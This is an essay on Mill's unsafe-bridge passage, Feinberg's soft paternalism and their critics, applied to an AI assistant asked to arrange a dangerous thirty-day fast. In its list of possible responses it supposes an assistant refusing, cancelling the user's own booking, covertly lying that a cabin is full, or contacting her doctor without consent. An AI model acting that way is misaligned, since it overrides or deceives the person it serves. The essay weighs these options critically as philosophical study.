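# Mill's unsafe bridge and Feinberg's soft paternalism: when an AI assistant may do more than warn

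## Mill's rule of liberty and what "paternalism" means

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against that person's will, for the person's own good. Standard examples are a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress. Modern debate usually starts from John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian philosopher, who argued in 1859 that nobody may compel a competent adult for that adult's own benefit. More than a century later, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a more detailed doctrine, soft paternalism, which lets others step in when a dangerous choice is not really the chooser's own. Both men were writing about people and governments, but AI assistants, meaning AI systems that advise or act on a user's request, raise the same problem whenever a user is set on a plan that endangers only the user.

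### The rule and its limits

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) for "one very simple principle", that society or any of its members may use power over an adult against his will only to keep him from harming other people. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" as compulsion, as well as legal penalties, and he applied the rule to mankind "individually or collectively". A neighbour who bullies someone into being prudent therefore breaks the rule, as a parliament can.

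In *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin objected that Mill's principle is neither one nor simple. He reads Mill as making two claims: that preventing harm to others is sometimes reason enough for compulsion, and that a person's own good never is. The dispute is over the second claim, since hardly anyone rejects the first.

The rule protects self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct whose risks fall on the person who chooses it or on others who consent to them. Mill knew the objection that nobody lives in isolation and that a man who ruins himself usually hurts his family too. He answered that conduct leaves the protected area when it breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts deserves blame for failing his creditors, and he would deserve the same blame if he had put their money into a prudent investment.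 Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though he would punish nobody simply for being drunk. He thought vaguer damage to society was worth bearing for the sake of freedom. On this view, a dangerous plan can be self-regarding for someone who lives alone but not for the parent of small children.

Mill wrote the rule for "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". He exempted children and young people below the legal age of adulthood, because he thought anyone who still needs the care of others also needs protection from his own actions. He also exempted whole societies that he considered backward, and thought despotism legitimate there so long as it improved the people under it. Few readers would defend that now, and it shows how much the rule depends on who decides that somebody is immature. In his example of an unsafe bridge, Mill also sets apart adults who have temporarily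 lost their judgment because they are delirious or too excited to reflect.

Dworkin reconstructs Mill's main argument for making the ban absolute. Restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it must justify it. Self-regarding conduct harms nobody else, so the only possible justification is the person's own good. But compulsion either fails to promote that good or does more damage than it prevents. The argument depends almost entirely on this last premise, which Mill supports with empirical claims. He holds that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can, and that outsiders act on general presumptions that may be false or may not fit the case. Critics disputed this premise. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen saw no proof that most adults know their interests so well, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that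 Mill had credited everyone with the settled desires of a middle-aged man.

Dworkin accepts that this argument could support at most a presumption against paternalism. He finds another argument in *On Liberty* that does support an absolute ban. It holds that coercing a person for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent, and that being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise. Unlike the first argument, which relies on outsiders judging badly, this one does not weaken as their judgment improves.

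Mill allowed one exception, a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He argued that we leave people's choices alone for the sake of their liberty, and this choice gives up all later liberty. Even here he said only that neither law nor public opinion should enforce the contract.

### What Mill lets anyone do short of compulsion

Mill did not want people to be indifferent to one another's good. He wanted them to exert themselves far more for it, by means other than "whips and scourges". If a course of action would be bad for someone, he wrote, that is a good reason to remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him, but not to compel him or make him suffer if he refuses. Chapter 4 adds that others may offer a person considerations and exhortations, and even push them on him, "but he himself is the final judge." People may therefore warn someone who has not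 asked for advice and may not want it. Mill also wished that they would point out one another's faults more freely than good manners then allowed.

Mill's shortest list of permitted measures is in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, where he says that society may express its disapproval of conduct that concerns nobody but the person himself only by "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance". He permits avoidance where people think it necessary "for their own good", meaning the good of those who stay away. They may decline someone's company, caution others against him, and prefer other people when they hand out optional favours, except favours that would help him improve. He may suffer severely as a result. Mill accepts this suffering when it is a by-product of other people using their own freedom, but not when they inflict it as punishment. So a friend may withdraw because she cannot bear to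 watch, but she probably may not threaten to withdraw in order to get her way.

Mill would let the law force a seller to label a poison, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Dworkin takes the same view of truth-in-advertising laws, which compel sellers but only give buyers information that any rational buyer may be presumed to want. Mill also thought people should be free to consult one another about the risks they mean to run, and wrote that "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." He was undecided only about advisers who make their living by encouraging what society thinks an evil, such as the keepers of gambling houses.

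### Hard and soft paternalism, and the view opposed to both

Dworkin's early essay tied paternalism to coercion. His later entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines it more broadly. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent and is motivated only by the belief that it will do them good. Lying counts as interference under this definition, as does withholding information the person has a right to have. An adviser who cannot use physical force can therefore still be a paternalist. Dworkin asks whether a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal has limited his liberty at all, and he does not settle the question.

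This definition depends largely on motive. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) imagines a factory whose workers need a supervisor's permission to go to the toilet. The workers will complain of paternalism, and with reason, since the rule treats them as children. But the managers want higher profits and care nothing for the workers' good, so Feinberg treats the case as a different thing with the same name. The same applies to a company that makes its assistant refuse medical questions for fear of lawsuits. Feinberg also disliked the word itself, which he thought "might have been invented by paternalism's enemies", because many laws that few people would repeal are based on protecting people from their own folly.

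Two climbers illustrate how the main positions differ. Ana and Ben are sober adults without dependants, and each is about to climb an old fixed rope. Ana has examined the rope and knows that it may break, but she wants to reach the summit enough to take the risk. Ben thinks the rope is new. A guide stands close enough to catch either of them by the harness.

Hard paternalism is the view that, to protect a competent adult, others may override even that adult's fully voluntary choice. On this view, a guide may stop Ben and, if the danger is grave enough, Ana too, even though she is not mistaken about the rope.

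Soft paternalism is Feinberg's view. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his formula, which permits the state to prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. The guide must let Ana climb. He may hold Ben, whose ignorance means that he has not really chosen this risk, and he must release him if Ben hears about the rope and still wants to go. If the guide cannot tell which climber knows, he may hold either one for long enough to ask. (Dworkin's encyclopedia entry, when it sets soft paternalism against hard, mentions only this finding-out.)

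Hard antipaternalism is the view that nobody may stop a competent, uncoerced adult for that adult's own good, even when the adult is ignorant or confused. The guide may shout to Ben that the rope is rotten, but if Ben doesn't hear or believe the warning, the guide may not restrain him. The philosopher Jessica Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, describes a broader version that protects every self-regarding choice by an adult, including coerced ones, and calls it implausible. Few philosophers hold either version. Arneson defended hard antipaternalism in 1980 and later gave it up, and Steven Wall has argued that consistency pushes even reluctant libertarians towards it.

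The fall would be the same for both climbers. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, C. L. Ten, a philosopher who wrote on Mill, separates the "decision-aspect" of conduct from its "consequence-aspect", and only the decision-aspect distinguishes Ben from Ana. A soft paternalist may act only when there is a flaw in the decision as well as a danger, while for a hard paternalist the danger can be enough. Begon therefore classes soft paternalism as a moderate form of antipaternalism, because it never lets anyone overrule a voluntary choice. Economists also use "soft paternalism" in a different sense from Feinberg's, to mean nudges, which steer people by the way a choice is presented and leave every option open.

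### One request to an assistant

Suppose a woman of forty has an AI assistant that can read her e-mail, make bookings and pay from her account. She asks it to book a cabin tonight and write a day-by-day schedule for thirty days alone there on nothing but water. She has no dependants. A fast of that length without medical supervision can kill. She may have done long fasts before and weighed the danger, or she may have got the idea last week from a video that didn't mention the danger, and her request would read the same either way.

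*Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview" and to give weight to the user's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Its example of respecting autonomy is a disagreement over how to fix a bug, where the assistant voices its concern and then does as the user wishes. A bad choice there would produce some bad code, but in the case of the fast, respect for her decision and concern for her wellbeing conflict sharply.

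The assistant could respond in any of these ways, roughly in order of force:

1. Explain. It describes what a month without food does to the body, as part of answering her.
2. Warn. It tells her, unasked, that the plan could kill her, and why.
3. Press. It argues against the plan, suggests a short fast under a doctor's eye, and comes back to the point after she has waved it away.
4. Pause and ask. It holds the booking until she has answered some questions, for instance whether she takes any medication.
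5. Decline. It refuses to write the schedule or book the cabin, tells her so, and leaves her free to do both herself.
6. Block or undo. It stops or reverses something she has done herself, for instance by cancelling her own booking.
7. Tell someone else. It writes to her sister, her doctor or the emergency services without her agreement.

Explaining, warning and pressing work only through her own judgment. Every response from the pause onwards goes beyond a warning, because it delays, withholds, prevents or reverses what she chose, or brings in a third person. Asking a question goes beyond a warning only if the booking has to wait for her answer. Telling someone else comes last because she cannot take the message back, and because the people who receive it may use force themselves. That placement is open to dispute, since a quiet word to her doctor might disrupt her plans less than a cancelled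 cabin.

An assistant could also do several of these things covertly, for example by claiming that the cabin is full or writing a schedule so vague that she gives up. Such deceit is plainly interference on Dworkin's definition, even though it looks gentler than an open refusal. It also takes away her chance to object or to go elsewhere.

Declining is hard to place in Mill's terms. He lets people withhold their company and optional favours, and a friend who won't drive her to the cabin hasn't compelled her. But an assistant that runs her bookings and payments is not quite in that friend's position. Blocking has a clearer counterpart in Mill's book, the passer-by who seizes a stranger at an unsafe bridge.

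## When Mill lets someone be stopped at the bridge, and when only warned

The unsafe bridge appears in *On Liberty* as a step in an argument about selling poisons. Mill asks how far the law may restrict a product that can kill by crime or by accident. He thinks guarding against accidents is a proper job for public authority, but he warns that governments abuse their power to prevent offences far more easily than their power to punish them, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier.

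### The wording of the passage

Mill says that if a person starts to cross a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe" and there is no time to warn him, a public officer "or any one else" may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". His reason is that liberty is doing what one desires, and the person does not desire to fall into the river. When harm is not certain and there is "only a danger of mischief", Mill holds that only the person himself can judge whether his motive is good enough for the risk, so others ought to warn him but not hold him back by force. The exceptions are a child and anyone who is delirious or in some state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection.

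"Ascertained" means that someone has already established that the bridge is unsafe, so a passer-by who merely dislikes the look of the planks may not seize anyone. "Any one else" extends the permission to private people, and "might" makes it a permission rather than a duty. The lack of time probably matters most. Mill allows seizing the man because nobody can warn him in time, so if there is time to shout, the permission lapses, even though the bridge is just as unsafe. An early version of Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the shortage of time with a language barrier, where the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can make him understand the danger. That seems a fair extension, because in both cases the warning cannot reach him.

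"Unsafe" is harder to interpret. An engineer who condemns a bridge has usually found that it may collapse under a man, not that it will. On a strict reading, such a bridge presents only a danger, so Mill would have the man warned and left alone, and would allow seizure only if the bridge were sure to give way. On a looser reading, the engineer's finding is enough to justify seizure, but then it is hard to see why Mill went on to contrast certainty with danger. The strict reading fits his reasoning better, since the man's desire not to fall is relevant only if he is going to fall. It also makes the permission to seize him very narrow.

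The exception for people who cannot reflect has the opposite problem. Hardly anyone has "the full use of the reflecting faculty" when angry, in love or late for work, so if Mill meant the phrase literally, the exception would leave little of the rule. But he sets a much lower standard elsewhere. Szerletics's *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* quotes his remark in chapter 3 that a person with "any tolerable amount of common sense and experience" does best to live in his own way. It is reasonable to read the exception in light of that remark and limit it to people whose judgment has plainly failed for the moment.

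Others may stop a person or only warn him, depending on whether the harm is certain, whether a warning can reach him in time, and whether he can reflect.

| Harm | Time to warn? | Person able to reflect | Child, or person too delirious, excited or absorbed to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | No | Seize him and turn him back (Mill's words settle this) | Seize (not stated, but it follows from the cases of uncertain harm) |
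| Certain | Yes | Warn him; **disputed** whether anyone may stop him if he knows and goes on | Stop (not stated, but it follows in the same way) |
| Uncertain | Yes | Only warn him (settled) | Mill lifts the ban on force (settled) |
| Uncertain | No | **Disputed** | Mill lifts the ban on force (settled, since the exception does not mention time) |

The woman who asks her assistant to arrange a thirty-day water fast belongs in the third row. The fast may kill her but is not certain to, and the assistant has time to warn her because they are already exchanging messages. Unless something has clouded her judgment, Mill allows a warning and forbids force. In this passage he does not say whether the assistant may refuse to help, because refusing is not forcible prevention.

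### A man who knows that the bridge will fall

Suppose the man has been warned, knows that the bridge is sure to collapse, and walks on. Mill limits others to a warning only when the harm is uncertain. Someone could infer that when the harm is certain, others may stop even a man who knows what he is doing, which would make Mill a hard paternalist in such cases.

Feinberg reads Mill differently. He thinks the seizure rests on a presumption that the man, like most people, does not want to run such a risk. If the man has heard the full warning and still wishes to go on, that is "his business alone". Ten, in the chapter on The Victorian Web, agrees that others should let the man go on if he persists after the warning, because a person may value what he is doing so highly that a risk of death is worth taking. According to the early encyclopedia entry, soft paternalists hold that if the man knows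 about the bridge, others must let him proceed even if he wants to commit suicide.

These readings go a little beyond the text. The clause about motive, on which Ten relies, appears in Mill's sentence on uncertain harm. So does the ban on forcible prevention, which the political philosopher Ben Saunders applies to the bridge in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* without mentioning that it is limited to uncertain harm (the paper is mainly about a different point, discussed below). Even so, Feinberg and Ten are probably right. Mill justifies the seizure on the ground that the man does not want to fall, and that justification fails if he does want to, or accepts the fall for the sake of something else. Also, if others could stop a man who already knows the danger, there would be no reason to allow the seizure only when there is no time to warn him.

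The best evidence on the other side is that Mill does not defer to a person's choice to enter a slavery contract, which ends all later choice. His other writings don't help much. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *John Stuart Mill* finds only a passing reference to suicide in *Utilitarianism* and no direct discussion of its ethics in any of his texts.

### An uncertain danger and no time to warn

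Mill says that a man about to cross a bridge that may or may not hold should only be warned, which is impossible if there is no time to warn him. Taken literally, Mill's rule still forbids force, so the man must be left to cross without knowing the risk. But Mill's reason for the rule is that only the man can judge whether his motive justifies the risk, and he cannot judge a risk he doesn't know about. That reason supports holding him just long enough to tell him. Saunders writes as if Mill's text gave this permission, although Mill wrote "turn him back" and did not mention telling the man anything afterwards.

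The argument for briefly stopping someone also weakens as the risk falls. Most people would cross a footbridge that had a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing, and a man running across it for the last train would miss the train if someone stopped him to discuss the odds. Mill doesn't say how high the risk must be to justify stopping someone, and he may not have noticed the low-risk case.

### Does the argument from desire prove too much?

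Mill argues that seizing the man does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall. He will fall if he crosses, so on this argument whoever stops him does not stop him from doing anything he desires.

But no smoker desires cancer either, and no climber desires a broken neck. If not wanting the bad outcome were enough to justify stopping someone, any hard paternalist could argue that the state may ban cigarettes and mountaineering and still leave everyone's liberty intact.

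The clause about motive blocks this, as some arithmetic that Mill does not use helps to show. Suppose that the bridge collapses with probability *p*, that getting across is worth *v* to the man, that falling would cost him *L*, and that staying put is worth nothing. Crossing is worth it to him if (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is 500 times *v*, he should cross when the risk is one in a thousand but not when it is one in a hundred. But if his sick daughter is on the other side, getting across may be worth a hundred times as much to him, and then he should cross even at one in a hundred. A stranger may know *p* better than he does and can make a fair guess at *L*, but has no idea how much getting across is worth to him.

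When *p* reaches 1, *v* no longer affects the comparison, because the man will never get across, however much he wants to. An outsider then does not need to know his motive. Smoking is different because the harm is uncertain, and a smoker who does not want cancer may still prefer smoking with the risk to not smoking. By Mill's rule, others may therefore only warn him.

A certain fall settles the question of motive only if the man wants to reach the other side. If he wants to fall, or wants something he can get before he falls, the bystander has misunderstood him. Requiring certainty also has a drawback when the danger falls just short of it. If the chance of falling is 99 in 100, crossing makes sense only to someone for whom reaching the far bank would be at least 99 times as good as falling would be bad. A bystander can be nearly sure that the man is not such a person, but on the strict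 reading may only warn him.

The argument has a gap even when the fall is certain because, as Saunders observes, a man who does not want to fall may still not consent to being seized. Someone who hates interference enough might rather fall. The usual defence, which Saunders finds in Arneson's article, is that the seizure is not contrary to the man's will. That holds only if "contrary to his will" means that he has a will against being seized. If it means anything not in accordance with his will, the seizure is contrary to his will because he never agreed to it.

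Mill does not always hold that stopping people takes nothing from them if they would hate the outcome. Ten quotes a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* in which Mill says that preventing people from doing what they are "inclined to" is always irksome and tends to starve some of their faculties. The man at the bridge is inclined to cross, so by that standard seizing him does infringe his liberty, though only slightly and with a very good excuse.

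Ten also uses the motive clause against a popular argument for compulsory seat belts. Dworkin and the philosophers Donald Regan and Jonathan Glover contrasted seat belts with mountaineering. They argued that making people wear a belt is a trivial imposition and going without one gains them almost nothing, whereas a climber may get enough out of the mountain to justify the danger. Ten replies that Mill said outsiders could not make this judgment. People admire climbers and so assume that climbing is worth a lot to them, but they do not admire drivers without belts and so assume that those drivers gain nothing, when some may find the belt a much greater nuisance than other people do. This is a good objection to judging other people's motives by one's own tastes, but it works best for a driver who has thought about the belt and rejected it, and many drivers have probably just forgotten to put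 it on.

### Ignorance or lack of consent

If the argument from desire cannot fully explain why the officer may seize the man, something else has to. Ten's explanation is the man's ignorance. The man does not know that the bridge is dangerous, and this flaw in his decision justifies a temporary restriction when there is no time to tell him. Ten also considers a man who, once he has learned the facts, condemns the people who stopped him. In his view they did nothing wrong, as long as they did not know at the time that he would object, but they would do wrong if they interfered again. The seizure is therefore not made right by the man's later approval, which nobody can check in advance.

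Saunders thinks Mill's rule should have said that the only justification for interfering with someone's liberty is to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it. A boxer consents to being hit, so nobody may step in to protect him. The man at the bridge does not know that he will fall, so he does not consent to falling, and others may stop him even though he endangers only himself. Consenting to an act need not mean consenting to all its consequences. Saunders suggests that, for Mill, it does mean consenting to the consequences the person knows about, which would explain why the informed smoker consents to his risk and the man at the bridge does not.

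The two explanations give the same answer for an ordinary stranger who has not heard about the bridge, but they may differ when the ignorance is his own fault. A man who pushes past a barrier without reading the notice on it is still ignorant, and nothing in Ten's account obviously rules out stopping him. Saunders raises the possibility that others should treat a culpably ignorant person as if he had consented, and so leave him alone. That is harsh when the man could drown for not reading a notice, and Saunders offers it only tentatively.

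Saunders's explanation covers the drunk, the child and the ignorant man with one idea, but it requires him to rewrite Mill's principle, which is about harm to others. He defends the change by suggesting that Mill overstated his rule on purpose. In an essay on Bentham, Mill says that writing meant to make people feel a truth has to exaggerate, and Saunders thinks he did this in *On Liberty* because he saw society leaning too far towards interference. Saunders concedes that, as far as he knows, Mill never admitted exaggerating in that book. In his 1980 article, Arneson instead treated the absolute ban as what Mill meant, and called Feinberg's principle "a very severe hedging" of it.

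Some writers doubt that the seizure is paternalism. As Saunders reports, the economist Bill New counts interference as paternalism only when it responds to someone's bad reasoning, not when it makes up for missing information. On New's view, the officer acts paternalistically if he grabs a delirious man, but not if he grabs one who just doesn't know the bridge is unsafe.

Szerletics challenges the usual reading of Mill on different grounds. On this reading, which he calls the "orthodox view", Mill opposes paternalism except toward people unable to decide for themselves, and the bridge example is one of the main pieces of evidence for it. Szerletics argues that any line between autonomous and non-autonomous choices is arbitrary, and that Mill was partly aware of this. Mill ties his exception to a person's actual condition (delirium or excitement) rather than to a label such as "lunatic". He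 complained that courts treated harmless oddities as evidence of insanity, and he wrote in a newspaper in 1858 that asylums treated inmates' sober statements as delusions. Szerletics admits that his conclusions about Mill are partly speculative.

His article helps more with the right-hand column of the table than with the seizure of a competent man. He quotes the bridge passage only as far as "infringement of his liberty", which leaves out Mill's reason, that the man does not desire to fall, and the contrast between certainty and danger. But his point about actual condition is useful. A person belongs in that column only if someone has reason to think that they cannot reflect now, and a diagnosis or a strange plan is not enough.

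### Poisons: measures between a warning and a ban

After the bridge example, Mill returns to poisons and says that "similar considerations" help to decide which rules are acceptable. If people used poison only for murder, it would be right to ban it. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and restricting murderers restricts these other buyers too.

The mildest rule Mill considers is the compulsory label. The warning is already in place, so a lack of time to give it is not a problem. Saunders thinks Mill brought up the bridge to defend such labels. Mill's claim that the buyer "cannot wish not to know" is too strong, as plenty of people would rather not know what is in the things they consume. But such a buyer can ignore the label and take the bottle home. Cohen-Almagor's *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* explains that Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, separates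 authoritative interference, where a government forbids or commands, from giving advice and publishing information. Mill thought authoritative interference had much less scope and always needed a stronger justification. A compulsory label combines the two, since it commands the seller but only informs the buyer.

Mill objects to requiring a doctor's certificate "in all cases" because it would make the poison impossible for some people to get, and more expensive for everybody, even for legitimate uses. He takes the expense seriously. Later in the chapter he rejects taxes on alcohol whose only purpose is to make it harder to get. He argues that such a tax differs only in degree from a ban, because a higher price is a ban for anyone who can't pay it and a penalty on everyone else. He also rejects cutting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, which he thinks treats working people as children.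 By this reasoning, an assistant that made the woman click through ten confirmation screens before it booked her cabin would differ only in degree from one that refused to book it.

Mill's option between the label and the certificate is what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", which is evidence created at the time of a transaction in case of a later dispute, such as the signatures and witnesses on a contract. Someone selling poison might have to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what he sold and how much, and what the buyer said he wanted it for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill thinks these rules would do little to hinder people from buying poison but would make it much harder to misuse it without being found out.

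The register is a measure against crime, however, and not against self-harm. The prospect of detection may put off someone who plans to poison his uncle, but it means nothing to a man who plans to drink the stuff himself. Mill also doesn't say that the seller may refuse a customer whose answer he dislikes. So the register does not give an assistant much authority to question the woman about her fast, or to keep a record of her answers for others to see. It would be a better precedent if she were asking how to put someone else on a thirty-day fast. For accidents to the buyer, the label is the only rule in the passage that Mill clearly endorses. (The seller's own profit is a further complication, and Mill thinks it can justify extra restrictions on those who sell drink.)

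### The slavery contract

The slavery contract is the hardest of Mill's examples to fit to his rule. If a competent adult sells himself into slavery for life, with time to consider and full knowledge of what this involves, then under the rule his own good is not a sufficient reason to overrule him. Yet Mill approves of the law that makes the contract void.

Mill gives two reasons, and they are not equally good. One is that the contract gives up all later liberty, which seems to prove too much. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission also gives up all later liberty, and so does a man who walks onto a bridge he knows will collapse. Mill concedes that his reasons have a "far wider application" and that the necessities of life limit them, but he does not say where the limits are. Ten adds that people constantly give up some of their freedom by contract, often for money or comfort and sometimes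 at a net loss of freedom, and Mill has no objection. Mill even argued against suppressing polygamy among the Mormons because the women had entered it voluntarily, though he thought the practice directly contrary to the principle of liberty.

Mill's other reason is that a slave's staying is no evidence of what he wants. When a person freely chooses something, his choice is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least endurable, and his staying when he could leave is continuing evidence of this. A slave cannot leave, so nothing is left to support the presumption in favour of his original choice.

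Commentators have tried several ways of reconciling the slavery contract with the rule. Szerletics cites Arneson for the option of disregarding the passage. He also quotes Cohen-Almagor, who says that anyone who agrees to be a slave is not rational enough to take responsibility for his future. That would make the case one of soft paternalism, but it infers incompetence from the foolishness of the choice, as Mill complained the lunacy courts did. Saunders argues that the would-be slave cannot coherently consent, so the harm is non-consensual, like the harm at the bridge. This is less convincing than his account of the bridge, because there is no contradiction in being free on Monday to give up one's freedom on Tuesday, and a person can fully understand the bargain and still accept it.

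The philosopher David Archard points out that a state which declines to enforce the contract does not stop anyone from choosing to live as a slave. Saunders answers that few people would pay for a slave whom the law would not force to obey, so refusing to enforce the contract comes close to making it impossible.

Ten's solution does the least damage to the rule. He imagines that after a few years the slave detests his life, his health is failing, and he refuses to obey. The owner goes to court. If the court enforces the contract, it helps the owner harm a man who is no longer willing, so refusing to enforce it prevents harm to others. Ten would let the courts enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal frequently and limited what the master could demand, and he would let a man serve another for life if he went on wanting to. The solution fits Mill's point about evidence, and also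 his remark that almost all agreements, except those about money, should leave people some liberty of "retractation". But people regret many agreements, so the solution could undermine other contracts too, and Ten relies on the gravity of the harm to separate slavery from the rest. Mill also held that someone who has led others to rely on him owes them something when he backs out.

If Ten is right, the slavery contract is poor evidence that anyone may stop a man who knowingly steps onto the collapsing bridge. The slave lives on and can change his mind, and a court that enforced the contract would then be forcing him against his will. If the bridge kills the man at once, he never becomes unwilling, and no one is enforcing a contract against him.

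The example applies more directly when a person asks to be held to a plan. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to book the cabin and to ignore any later message asking it to arrange a lift home before day thirty, however much she begs. If she writes on day nine that she wants to leave, the instruction from day one is evidence of what she wanted that day. An assistant that obeyed it would enforce her earlier will against her present one, and nothing in Mill's rule justifies that.

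## Feinberg's soft paternalism and the case against it

Feinberg would let a man who knows the bridge will collapse walk onto it, but would stop a man who refuses to believe it will. Both results follow from the soft paternalist principle on page 12 of *Harm to Self*, that the state may prevent self-harming conduct "when but only when" it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or may intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. A choice is voluntary enough, roughly, when the person is informed, uncoerced and clear-headed to the degree that the stakes require. The same test applies if B wants A to do something dangerous to him. The state may stop them only to the extent that B's consent is not voluntary.

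The principle goes back to an earlier article, *Legal Paternalism*, in which Feinberg (1971) attacked the idea that the state may coerce adults to keep them from harming themselves. He thought that this idea, put bluntly, made the state a permanent guardian that knows people's interests better than they do, and that adults treated as children would in time become like children. Yet he also thought some laws that seem to protect people from themselves are reasonable. He used soft paternalism to defend those laws without accepting the idea behind hard paternalism.

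### A choice that is not the person's own

Feinberg defends the principle by arguing that others should ask "whether or not the choice is truly his", not whether it is wise or safe. A choice that comes from ignorance, coercion, derangement or drugs may be "as alien to him as the choices of someone else". The law already protects people from what others choose for them, and he thought it could protect them from these choices on similar grounds.

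A foolish choice can still be entirely the person's own. Feinberg points out in a note to the 1971 article that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable, just as great philosophers hold doctrines that other great philosophers do. So thinking that someone's plan is crazy is not by itself a reason to stop it.

One of Feinberg's examples in *Harm to Self* is a normally calm person who has been experimenting with hard drugs, goes into a sudden frenzy and seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg says that bystanders who know about the drugs may stop him, because the frenzied desire is not his "real choice". Besides the danger, the bystanders know that the man is usually calm, that he has taken drugs and that the change was sudden, and each of these facts is evidence about the state of his judgment. Feinberg would not let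 the law interfere with a person who wanted to end his life if he showed none of these signs and his death would not directly harm anyone else's interests.

In another example, B is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a proposal from A that would be very dangerous for B. The state may block the deal until someone can find out what B really wants. The next morning B is sober, hears all the facts and agrees again. The proposal is just as dangerous, but Feinberg holds that the state no longer has any ground for stopping it. Anyone who still wants the state to stop it would have to defend hard paternalism.

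Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), replied that it is an exaggeration to call nonvoluntary choices the choices of nobody. A man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road may be acting in character. He may even like being impulsive, and still like it after a crash. If others stop him, he may well protest sincerely that it is his life. This seems right about impulsive people, but the objection has much less force for a man who eats arsenic thinking it is salt.

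### Whether this is paternalism at all

The American philosopher Tom L. Beauchamp argued that soft paternalism, which he called "weak", is not paternalism in any interesting sense. In his view, someone who unknowingly endangers himself needs protection from something that is "precisely not himself", so the principle that forbids harming others already covers these cases.

Feinberg accepted the observation but not the conclusion. When a man is alone with his poisoned food, there is no one else to restrain, arrest or convict, and Feinberg thought it would be an "absurd fiction" to treat ignorance or drunkenness as a person. But he agreed with Beauchamp about cases with two parties. If A goes ahead with the dangerous proposal while B is drunk, A wrongs B, and the state can stop A simply to prevent harm to another person.

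The argument depends on two meanings of "harm". The principle against harming others counts only wrongful injury, and under the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody is wronged by what he consents to. Paternalists count any damage to a person's interests, whether he consented or not. If B soberly consents to something risky that A will do to him, A does not wrong him by going ahead, though the risk to his interests remains.

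Feinberg concluded that soft paternalism is "really no kind of paternalism at all". He would have preferred to call it soft antipaternalism, and kept the usual name only because he thought a new one would confuse readers. The classification matters to anyone asked for help. If Beauchamp and Feinberg are right about the drunken deal, A has a reason to hold back even if A is not a paternalist of any kind.

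### Evidence of a person's good, or a right to decide

Mill treats a voluntary choice as evidence of what is good for the person who makes it, so he could set aside the choice to become a slave. But evidence can mislead, and if others could show that a man was about to ruin himself, it is not obvious why his choice should still count. In the 1971 article, Feinberg found another argument in *On Liberty*. Mill likes political words such as "independence" and "sovereignty", which suggest that a person rules his own life as a state rules its territory. On that reading, people have a right to be wrong, and even to "go to hell on their own". Feinberg preferred this argument, though he was surprised that a utilitarian had made it.

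*Harm to Self* develops the idea of personal sovereignty, a person's right to decide for himself. Feinberg argues that when this right conflicts with the person's own good, the right should win. He counts both letting the person's good win and weighing the two in each case as hard paternalism. Another option is to deny that the two ever conflict, which Feinberg thinks Mill was sometimes tempted to do but could not prove. He says Mill made such a strong case for the usefulness of letting people decide that he "fool[ed] both himself and his critics" into thinking that he opposed paternalism without exception.

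To defend this view, Feinberg asks readers to imagine that someone has stopped them from doing something bad for them. If they had got a fact wrong, they would be glad of the correction. If they knew the facts but valued the risk differently, they would resent having someone else's values imposed on them. They would also not want to be stopped if they had chosen to give up some of their own good for another person or a cause. Feinberg thinks people would not really govern themselves without a "right to err". He admits he cannot prove this, and hopes readers will recognise an attitude they already have towards their own lives. A reader who would not resent the interference has little reason to be convinced.

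The right belongs equally to every competent adult. Feinberg borrows from the philosopher Daniel Wikler the idea that competence has a threshold, above which extra intelligence is "an unused surplus", so a person who barely meets it is as entitled to run her own life as the wisest person. The right covers only self-regarding decisions, and in an emergency there may be hardly any of these. In a besieged fort where every defender counts, a man who withdraws to kill himself endangers everyone else, so he can't claim that his decision is nobody else's business.

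Within those limits Feinberg allows no exceptions for small interferences. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, as a squadron of jets over its capital does, even though the jets are much more serious. So he does not accept the argument that a seat-belt law infringes people's sovereignty only a little and that the gain in safety makes up for it. He considered protecting only large decisions, such as whom to marry and what work to do, which would have let legislators require seat belts. He rejected this because the line would be arbitrary. Many motorcyclists would find a helmet a small nuisance, but for some, riding without one is part of the life they have chosen.

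Sovereignty also extends to a person's own future. Feinberg discusses a case in which a young man, Boris, makes a commitment on principle and gets his wife to promise to hold him to it. Years later he has changed and begs her to release him. Feinberg thinks the promise still binds her, because young Boris made his choice freely and foresaw that he might change. But he adds that if refusing would make Boris permanently miserable, perhaps she ought to break her promise out of "simple humanity".

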